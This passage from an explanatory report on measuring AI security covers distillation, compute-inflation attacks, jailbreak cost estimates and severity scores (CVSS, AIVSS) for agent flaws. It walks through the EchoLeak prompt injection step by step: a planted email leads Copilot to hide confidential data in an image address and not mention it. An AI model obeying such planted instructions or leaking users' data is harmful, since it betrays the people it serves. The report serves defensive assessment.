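A copied model's agreement with the original is a different measure from its accuracy. If the two models are each right on 90% of questions but make their mistakes on different ones, they agree on only 80%. A competitor who wants a good product cares about the copy's accuracy, while an attacker who wants to practise evasion on the copy needs high agreement, including on the original's mistakes.

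Copying has since happened on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that the accusation added to US concerns about Chinese firms gaining an unfair advantage.

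The average account had roughly 670 exchanges, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not have stopped it. If each exchange cost between 1 and 10 cents, the total would be $160,000 to $1.6 million, which is small for an AI developer.

These numbers measure the effort that went into copying, but not how much the copies gained. Measuring that gain would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs, which outsiders can't do. A high query count alone is also weak evidence of theft, because legitimate customers may send millions of requests. Anthropic bases its case on the fraudulent accounts and its terms of service, and acknowledges that it is normal for developers to distill their own models.

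### Attacks that inflate computation

Some attacks on availability make a model do far more computation than a request should need. Many language models reason at length before they answer, and each token uses computing power or adds to the bill. An attacker can send a request that triggers very long reasoning, or plant such a task in a web page that other people's agents will read. The service may keep running but become slow or expensive.

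The basic measure is a ratio, which testers can calculate for cost or for delay:

inflation = cost or delay of an attacked request ÷ cost or delay of an ordinary one

A hypothetical service produces 50 tokens per second at $10 per million tokens. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens costs half a cent and takes 10 seconds. An attack that lengthens the answer to 20,000 tokens raises the cost to 20 cents and the delay to nearly seven minutes, inflating both by a factor of 40.

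If 1% of requests are attacks of this kind, the service does 39% more work in total. If it has spare computers, the result is mainly a higher bill. If it doesn't, requests pile up and ordinary users also wait, so testers should measure the delay for other users as well as for the attacked request.

The ratio doesn't show who pays for the computation. An attacker who pays for every token covers the cost of the attack, while one with a flat-rate subscription passes most of it to the provider. Planting text on a page that agents read is even cheaper for the attacker. If the page costs $1 to publish and 1,000 agents each use an extra 19.5 cents of computation when they read it, the attack causes $195 of extra computation.

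Unlike most risks from attacks on AI, the cost of excessive output is easy to cap. If the service stops every answer at 2,000 tokens, no request can produce more than 2 cents' worth of output. However, the limit also cuts off legitimate answers that need to be longer, and an agent that may make hundreds of model calls needs a limit for the whole task.

### The price of a jailbreak

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models' safeguards against misuse. It ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how many dollars an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

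Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for hacking alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

The $58 is the estimated price of an attack that FAR.AI found. The $14,000 is a lower limit, based on a search that found no attack. FAR.AI warns that this limit holds only for its own tools and a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

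Expert hours are a better measure for that kind of attacker. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing of that model, often within hours.

At an assumed $200 an hour, even ten hours of expert work would cost $2,000, far below FAR.AI's $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because AISI's testers could adapt to what they saw and had information from OpenAI that real attackers don't have, including the exact wording of its policies and live feedback from its classifiers, so an outsider would probably need longer. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

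A developer's spending is a poor guide to the attacker's cost. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak they produced initially worked on 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and on 0% after OpenAI improved its defences, but AISI's experts still bypassed the defences.

Expert hours also depend heavily on what the attacker wants and what others have already published. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break the biological safeguards of the first and more than 7 hours for the second. The first attack was faster because it used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, other attackers might be able to break the second system in minutes until the developer fixed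 it. AISI also found that the same model could take far less time to break for other kinds of misuse.

### Automation and the age of a cost figure

Automating an attack replaces expert hours with computing time, which is usually cheaper and easier to buy in bulk. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the hours experts needed without it no longer indicate what an attack costs.

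The cost of an attack also depends on the prices the attacker pays. In the example of the $25 attack, if a cheaper model can write each attempt for $0.01 instead of $0.05, the cost per success falls to $5, although the target has not changed and its ASR is still 0.2%. A company that decided it was safe because an attack cost more than the attacker could gain would have to check again.

Better defences can make an older figure too low. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so jailbreaking it may take more hours than AISI needed for the older model.

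Cost figures stay useful for longer if testers publish the quantities behind them. If a report gives 500 attempts per success and the price of each attempt, rather than only a final figure such as $25, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change without repeating the test.

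## Severity scores for AI vulnerabilities, from EchoLeak to AIVSS

The cost of an attack doesn't indicate how much damage it does. Security teams usually rate the damage with a severity score from 0 to 10, which helps them decide what to fix first. They use CVSS for software flaws. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, is developing AIVSS to extend CVSS to AI agents.

EchoLeak, a flaw in an AI assistant, has a CVSS score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both scores depend on judgments about which experts can reasonably disagree, so they are less precise than they look.

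### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an outsider could have used it to steal data with a single email:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business text but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
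3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential data into the web address of an image in its reply.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

The security company Aim Security built a working EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The attack got past separate filters for planted instructions and outside links, as well as a restriction on where images could come from. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. In June it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

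### How CVSS produces a score

CVSS version 3.1 asks eight basic questions about a flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, contains both sets of answers for EchoLeak:

| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | Low |
| What access does the attacker need first? | None | None |
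| Does a user have to take part? | No | No |
| Does the damage reach beyond the flawed component? | Yes | No |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | High |
| How much integrity is lost? | Low | None |
| How much availability is lost? | None | None |
| **Score** | **9.3** | **7.5** |

Each answer has a fixed numerical value. The first four answers produce a score for how easy the attack is, which is 3.9 in both cases. The other answers produce an impact score of 4.7 for Microsoft and 3.6 for NVD. If the damage stays within the flawed component, CVSS adds the two scores. If it spreads, CVSS also multiplies the sum by 1.08:

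NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3

Scope, the CVSS term for whether damage extends beyond the flawed component, affects the score more than integrity does. Changing only the scope answer would raise NVD's score to 8.6, compared with 8.2 for changing only the integrity answer. *ReVul-CoT* (2025) says scope depends on whether a flaw affects resources outside its "immediate security context". Copilot leaked emails and files stored by other Microsoft services, which suggests that the damage extended beyond Copilot. But an assessor could treat Microsoft 365 as one system and conclude that the damage stayed within it.

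Microsoft and NVD both scored the attack as requiring no user interaction, because the employee never clicks on anything. But the attack works only after the employee asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. If both had counted that question as user interaction, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NVD's 6.5. CVSS 4.0, the newer version, has an intermediate value for users who take part without knowing it.

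These differences matter because companies often act on severity bands. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. A company that fixes Critical flaws within days and High ones within a month would have to decide whose score to use. Customers avoided that decision with EchoLeak only because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

### What CVSS leaves out for AI systems

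No CVSS metric records how often an attack works. This seldom matters for ordinary software, where the same input usually has the same effect every time. But a planted instruction that hijacks an AI agent once in 200 tries could get the same CVSS score as one that works nearly every time. The success rate can also change with a new version of the model, even if the rest of the product stays the same. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating AI risks, cites earlier research that found CVSS limited where an AI system's behaviour is dynamic or non-deterministic.

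CVSS also doesn't measure whether the victim would notice the attack. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. ShadowLeak sent the stolen data out from the service's servers, so the customer's monitoring might have recorded nothing.

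There is some evidence that older scoring systems don't distinguish well between attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 such attacks with CVSS and three other systems. The scores varied little, even between attack types as different as jailbreaks, prompt injection and model theft. Three language models produced the ratings, with human checks, so some of the similarity may be due to the raters. Still, scores this similar don't help in deciding which attack to deal with first.

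### The ten factors in AIVSS

AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP describes the method in *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks v0.8* (2026). OWASP released v0.8 on March 19 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and it still appears to be the latest version.

OWASP reasons that a database flaw does more harm in an agent that can email the data to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

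The assessor scores ten factors, each as 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 if the agent | 1 if the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | needs a person's approval for every action | acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | has no tools, or can only read | has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases |
| Language | takes only structured inputs | plans and uses tools in response to plain-language prompts |
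| Context | ignores its surroundings | makes decisions using many signals from its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | always does the same with the same input | varies a lot, with weak limits |
| Opacity | leaves a full record of its decisions | leaves no way to find out why it acted |
| Persistence | remembers nothing | keeps memories from one session to the next |
| Identity | has one fixed account | can take on other roles while it works |
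| Multi-agent | works alone | coordinates with many other agents |
| Self-modification | can't change itself | can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The non-determinism factor only partly fills the gap in CVSS. It raises the score of an agent whose behaviour varies, but AIVSS has no input for a measured attack success rate. Two agents with the same design and safeguards would get the same score even if an injection worked on one of them in 1% of attempts and on the other in 60%.

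AIVSS accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores, and EchoLeak's record has only a version 3.1 score, so someone would have to rescore the flaw. Version 4.0 replaces the scope question with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems. This suits agents better, because a hijacked agent can often reach other systems. Version 4.0 also has no simple formula. OWASP explains in an earlier version of AIVSS, from 2025, that experts judged how severe whole groups of answers were, and a calculator makes small deductions for the milder combinations within each group.

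### Two worked examples

AIVSS calculates the increase, or uplift, from the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default because attackers can often reuse a demonstrated prompt injection by copying its text. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

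In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a company's public relations agent uses as its memory. The agent then leaks internal information. The CVSS score is only 5.8, partly because the attacker already needs privileged access. The agent gets full points for autonomy, language, context, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and half points for tools, non-determinism and multi-agent work, for a total of 7.5:

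uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1.00 = 8.9

The flaw moves from Medium to High. In another example, an attacker gets a public-facing agent to misuse its coding tools and infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0:

uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.9

The tool misuse agent has a higher factor sum but a much smaller uplift, because its CVSS score was already near the maximum.

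### Crowding at the top of the scale

OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its main categories of agent risk. The 2025 version covered the same categories with a different formula:

| Example | CVSS in v0.8 | Factor sum in v0.8 | AIVSS v0.8 | AIVSS in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a coordinating agent | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
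| Supply chain attack | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Shutdown of a water supply | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Gradual change of an agent's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

The CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and include all four severity bands. The AIVSS v0.8 scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three rated High. OWASP may have chosen severe examples, but that can't explain why their AIVSS scores are so much closer together than their CVSS scores.

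The formula explains most of it. For an agent with a factor sum of 7.5, a demonstrated attack and no effective safeguards, it simplifies to:

AIVSS = 7.3 + 0.27 × CVSS

Every flaw in such an agent is therefore rated at least High, even one with a CVSS score of 0.1. A CVSS score of 6.2 is enough for Critical. Differences between flaws' CVSS scores also shrink to about a quarter of their size, which makes it harder to prioritize flaws in the same agent.

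Some of the uplift also seems to count the same danger twice. In the tool misuse example, the CVSS score already includes maximum damage to other systems, because the agent has access to internal development tools. The agent then gets full points for both its powerful tools and its links to other agents in the development process.

The 2025 formula had the opposite problem of scoring some vulnerabilities too low. It averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by 0.97. A supply chain attack that took over the whole computer had a CVSS score of 9.3, but its AIVSS score was only 5.0 because the factor sum was 1.0. Rating a complete takeover Medium because the computer runs an AI agent makes little sense. The new formula fixes this because the uplift can't be negative.

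OWASP also raised the factor sum for the supply chain example from 1.0 to 6.5, although the scenario had hardly changed. In 2025 it argued that the agent was the target of an ordinary software attack and that its abilities did little to make the attack worse. In 2026 it gave full points for six factors, including autonomy, tools and identity. The increase barely affects the new score, which would be 9.4 with the old sum, but a similar difference in the sum could move a flaw with a low CVSS score by a whole severity band.

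### The mitigation factor and the floor

OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", to which AIVSS adds the agent's contribution. Strong safeguards can take the final score below that floor. For the tool misuse example:

AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 0.67 = 6.6

One defense of this is that the floor applies before safeguards, which a CVSS base score also leaves out. But a manager who sees 9.4 for the flaw and 6.6 for the agent might conclude that the agent's autonomy and tools make it safer.

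The multiplier also caps severity, since it reduces even a score of 10 to 6.7 with strong safeguards and 8.3 with partial ones. No flaw with strong safeguards can be rated High, and none with partial safeguards can be rated Critical, however much damage it would do if the safeguards failed. Applying the multiplier only to the uplift would keep the score above the floor, but strong safeguards would then reduce the tool misuse score only from 9.9 to 9.8.

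A single judgment about safeguards can therefore move a flaw down two bands. OWASP requires evidence that strong safeguards work under real conditions, and by default assumes they don't. This caution is justified, because adaptive attackers have broken many defences that looked nearly perfect in fixed tests. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their safeguards work. Until then, the value is based on the designers' judgment that safeguards can remove at most about a third of the severity.

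### Equal weights

All ten factors count equally in the sum. In the poisoned-memory example, each full point adds about 0.4 to the score. The company could lower the score from 8.9 to 8.4 by having a person approve everything the agent publishes, which might stop the leak. It could get the same reduction by keeping complete records of the agent's decisions, which would mainly help explain the leak afterwards. OWASP lists the most important factors for each category of risk, but the formula doesn't use that list.

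The examples also don't always follow OWASP's own scoring guide. The public relations agent gets a full point for self-modification because it retrieves material from the poisoned database, but the guide reserves that point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. Without that point, the score would again be 8.4. The flaw would still be rated High, which is a reason to pay more attention to the severity band than to the exact score.

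### Reading scores by band

OWASP similarly warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but don't measure the distance between them. The increase in harm from 5 to 6 may be very different from the increase from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore advises users not to average scores across flaws. It also advises them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are Critical, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from Medium to High.

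The advice is sensible, but it makes the crowding more serious, because if differences within a band don't count, AIVSS can't rank the seven Critical examples. The edges of the bands are also somewhat arbitrary. If attackers started using the poisoned-memory flaw, its threat multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1.00 and its score from 8.9 to 9.0, which is Critical. The formula also adds and multiplies ratings that have no fixed distance between them, so the warning about averages applies to some extent to every score.

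OWASP adds that AIVSS and CVSS scores aren't directly comparable, even though they use the same severity bands. A team that keeps agent flaws and ordinary software flaws in one queue would tend to fix the agent flaws first, because AIVSS raises only their scores.

### Decision trees and graded actions

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids this arithmetic by using a decision tree, in which the answers to a few questions lead to a decision about how urgently to act. For EchoLeak, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total technical impact. An organisation can then consider how much it depends on the affected system. OWASP is working on an SSVC companion to AIVSS that would turn severity bands into decisions suited to each organisation.

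SSVC still depends on judgment. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a log of changes to the EchoLeak record, lists the technical impact as "partial" on June 11, 2025, but the current entry, dated June 14, lists it as "total". Assigning the ratings can also take a lot of work. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 Microsoft flaws, and a security team had to go through every flaw to assign the SSVC ratings.

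Another approach is to rate what an agent did under attack instead of what its design might allow. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action in each test run on a scale from 0 to 6. An agent that ignores the planted instructions gets 0, and one that sends data to an outside address and then deletes the sent message gets 6. In AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents, one defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let through an action outside the agent's proper scope. The scale uses records that existing tests produce, but it can't rate an attack that nobody has run.

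### AIVSS as a triage tool

AIVSS needs only a description of the flaw and the agent, so a team can use it before anyone has built an attack. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used version 0.5 to examine the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI agents pay for things. No complete public deployment existed, so they had no incidents or attack success rates to consult. They listed 48 threats, eight of which scored High in at least one type of deployment, and then built working attacks that covered those eight. A rough score suits this use because a mistake would mostly affect the order in which they investigated the threats.

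Eight experts each rated 15 threats to check whether other people would get the same results as the original assessment. They answered the CVSS questions and scored the ten factors without calculating a total. Their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases.

Part of that agreement may be due to chance, since there are only a few bands and many threats may fall into the same one. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, but with only 25 different threats the true value could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98. The experts also had stricter rules than OWASP's for non-determinism and self-modification, and practised on two examples first. Trained people can apparently apply the system consistently, but their agreement doesn't establish that High threats cause more harm than Medium ones.

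The result also applies to the old formula. In Aviv and colleagues' main example, an attacker plants misleading text before a purchase. This threat has a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. From these inputs, v0.5 gives a score of 7.2, while v0.8 would give 9.4. Another threat, the reuse of a valid payment authorisation, would rise from 6.3 to 9.3. The first threat would move from High to Critical and the second from Medium to Critical, so v0.8 would probably rate many more threats as urgent.

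A team that uses v0.8 for triage can recover some of the lost detail by recording the CVSS score and the ten factors beside the total. OWASP makes this optional, but these inputs often help a team choose a fix. For the agent whose goal an attacker gradually changes, the CVSS score is 2.1 and the uplift is 5.0, so most of the total comes from the agent's design. In such cases OWASP recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone would barely lower the total.

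## Trust scores, from the NIST user trust model to RiskRubric

AIVSS rates one flaw at a time, but a company choosing an AI model usually wants a rating of the whole model. Several organisations provide one by combining tests of security, privacy, reliability and other qualities into a single score. People often call the result a trust score, although it measures trustworthiness (how well the system performs) rather than trust (how far people rely on it).

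The employee who reviews agent B's replies at the shop may trust the agent too much and stop checking carefully, or trust it too little and spend hours rewriting replies that were fine. A test of the agent alone can't detect either problem.

### The NIST user trust model

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021) proposed a formula for how much a person trusts an AI system. NIST published the report as a draft and withdrew it in January 2023 without naming a replacement, so it isn't official guidance. The formula is still worth examining because some of its problems recur in the scores companies use now.

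Stanton and Jensen start from the observation that some people use cash machines and others avoid them, although the machines are the same. Part of the difference must therefore come from the people. Their formula has one factor for the user and one for the system as the user sees it:

trust = user's readiness to trust AI × perceived trustworthiness

perceived trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

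Every value is between 0 and 1. Readiness to trust depends on things like personality, culture and experience with AI, and user experience is mainly how easy the system is to use. The last factor covers nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. The calculation has three steps:

1. The user rates from 1 to 10 how much each characteristic matters in the situation. Dividing each rating by the sum of all nine gives its *pertinence*.
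2. Dividing the system's measured value for each characteristic by the risk of the situation, also from 1 to 10, gives its *sufficiency*.
3. Multiplying pertinence by sufficiency for each characteristic and adding up the nine results gives the perceived technical trustworthiness.

The draft compares a doctor who uses a diagnostic system in a critical care unit with a student who uses a music recommender. Both systems are 90% accurate, and both users give accuracy a 9:

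| | Medical diagnosis | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the nine ratings | 65 | 44 |
| Pertinence of accuracy | 9 ÷ 65 = 0.138 | 9 ÷ 44 = 0.205 |
| Risk | 10 | 2 |
| Sufficiency of accuracy | 0.9 ÷ 10 = 0.09 | 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.45 |
| Contribution of accuracy | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| Total for all nine characteristics | 0.074 | 0.288 |

The draft miscalculates the doctor's pertinence as 0.1238, but correcting it makes little difference. The same accuracy contributes over seven times as much to the student's trust as to the doctor's. Stanton and Jensen calculate only the contribution of accuracy. The last row shows the result of applying their formula to all their ratings and values.

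The music recommender's total is almost four times the medical system's, although it is worse by its own user's standards. Before the division by risk, its weighted average is 58%, compared with 74% for the medical system. The recommender scores 30% for security and 0% for privacy.

Dividing by risk also limits how high trust can go. At a risk of 10, a system that scored 100% on everything would get a total of 0.1. Stanton and Jensen treat this total as the likelihood that the user will trust the system, so a doctor would trust a perfect diagnostic system at most 10% of the time. A minimum standard that rises with the risk would be more realistic, since people can demand more of medical systems without distrusting all of them.

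Strengths can also hide a serious weakness. The doctor gives accountability the highest rating, but the medical system scores 0% for it. Raising that score to 100% would increase the total only from 0.074 to 0.089.

Stanton and Jensen call the formula illustrative and leave open how to measure pertinence, sufficiency and risk. They also give no numbers for user experience or for the two users' readiness to trust, so nobody can calculate the full trust value in their examples.

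Even a complete formula would only predict how much people trust a system, and more trust isn't always better. Stanton and Jensen describe an experiment in which people had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was any increasing series, but most people guessed "add 2" and tried only sequences that fit. Distrustful people were more likely to try sequences that broke their guess, which is how to discover that the guess is wrong.

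### Whether people rely on AI when they should

To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers observe what people do with correct and incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell the two apart and act accordingly. There are two ways to fail:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice

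Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved reasoning puzzles designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with the baseline, accuracy rose 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7%, according to Ars Technica (*"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*).

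If the chatbot's right answers raise accuracy by 25 points and its wrong answers lower it by 15, the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. A company that measured only its staff's overall accuracy could therefore see an improvement without noticing that staff accept most of the chatbot's mistakes.

Shaw and Nave also found that people with higher trust in AI followed it less critically. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the bonus and feedback raised how often participants rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%.

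Feedback seems to matter a good deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to how good the model's advice had been. Those who didn't were as likely to be persuaded by a model that had just been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right. This is discouraging for security, because an employee who approves a message that leaks data may never find out that it did.

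Some researchers combine both kinds of correct behaviour into one rate:

appropriate reliance = (correct advice followed + wrong advice overruled) ÷ all decisions

This rate can rise even if people get no better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), it rose from 61.8% when participants saw only an overall recommendation to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of data. But the participants had simply followed the AI more often, and the AI was right in 75% of cases. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%, more than any of the groups. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

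People sometimes do better than this. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI helpers. The teams gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of the chances for the AI to correct them. The 1.7% isn't comparable with Shaw and Nave's 73.2%, because it covers only cases in which the team already had the right answer. The rate rose above 10% when the AI helpers agreed on a wrong answer, so asking a second AI may make people more confident in a mistake.

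### RiskRubric

Composite scores rate only the system, not the user. In early academic work, DecodingTrust (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight qualities, and TrustLLM (2024) compared 16 models on six. Industry has since turned the idea into ratings that buyers can look up, such as RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry group, launched in September 2025.

Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) lists three security companies as partners: Noma Security, Haize Labs and Harmonic. Noma's software automated the tests. RiskRubric gives each model a score from 0 to 100 on six "pillars", then combines them into a total and a grade from A to F. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, describes what the testers examine, and Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, gives the original weights and those planned for version 2:

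| Pillar | What the testers examine | Weight in 2025 | Weight in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published data sources, training details and licence | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | How much the answers vary between repeats | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and hostile code | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Requests for personal data and leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
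| Safety | Filters for harmful content | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | The model's history and improvement | 5% | none |
| Excessive agency | Whether the system stays within its limits | none | 16% |

RiskRubric tests each model with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial ones. In September 2025, total scores ranged from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, and 54% of the models got an A or a B, according to Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025).

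The 2025 version rated only models. The shop's two email agents use the same model, so they would get the same grade, although agent B is far riskier. Version 2, which CSA planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, also covers agents and the servers that connect them to tools. It drops the reputation pillar because, as Catteddu explains, that pillar mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. Version 2 also has a new pillar and new weights, which can change a model's total even if the model stays the same, so old and new grades aren't comparable.

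Version 2 also lets several organisations run the tests, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, and a confidence index shows how many contributed to a score. This is better than relying on one company's software, but three testers using similar prompts would raise the index without adding much evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases the scores on impact, likelihood and attack success rates, so the grades could also be affected if testers use different judges or make different numbers of attempts.

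The testers have commercial interests too. Tarre (2026) reports in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for version 2 and that the company is launching an assessment service based on it. CSA requires testers to keep their raw results for audit and to disclose when they score their own or an affiliate's products. Catteddu's list of requirements doesn't mention paying customers' products.

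### How weights and scales decide a ranking

Suppose two models have these invented scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 90 | 70 |
| Privacy | 60 | 85 |
| Total with equal weights | 75 | 77.5 |
| Total with 70% for security and 30% for privacy | 81 | 74.5 |

Model B ranks higher when security and privacy have equal weights, and model A ranks higher when security has 70% of the combined weight. The ranking changes when security's share passes 55.6%. RiskRubric's 2025 weights, 25% for security and 20% for privacy, give security that share, so the two models would tie if their other scores were equal. The version 2 weights have the same ratio.

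The right weights for a trust score depend on what the buyer needs, so no test result can determine them. A hospital may care most about privacy, while a company whose agent handles only public documents may care most about security.

The choice of scale can change a ranking as much as the choice of weights. Before averaging, testers have to convert each measurement to a common range on which higher is better. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, do this for an attacker's AUC:

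privacy = 2 − 2 × attacker's AUC

The privacy score ranges from 1, when an attack's AUC is 0.5 (no better than guessing), to 0, when the attack is perfect and its AUC is 1. On this scale, model A's privacy score of 60 out of 100 would correspond to an AUC of 0.70, and model B's 85 to an AUC of 0.575.

A tester could reasonably use 1 − AUC instead, which also rises as the attack gets weaker. The privacy scores would then be 30 and 42.5. With equal weights, model A's total would be 60 and model B's 56.25, so model A would rank higher. The attack results are the same, but the new scale halves the privacy gap between the models, which affects the ranking as much as halving privacy's weight would.

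On some scales, a system's score also depends on which other systems are in the comparison. For fairness, Binkyte and colleagues measure how much a model's predictions change when a sensitive fact about a person changes, then divide the result by a maximum value. If that maximum comes from the worst model in the comparison, adding an even worse one raises the fairness scores of all the others.

Rescaling doesn't fix a poor measure either. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that exposes one user in a thousand. Its AUC is about 0.501, which the formula converts to a privacy score of 0.998, so the system looks almost perfectly private.

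### Trade-offs between qualities

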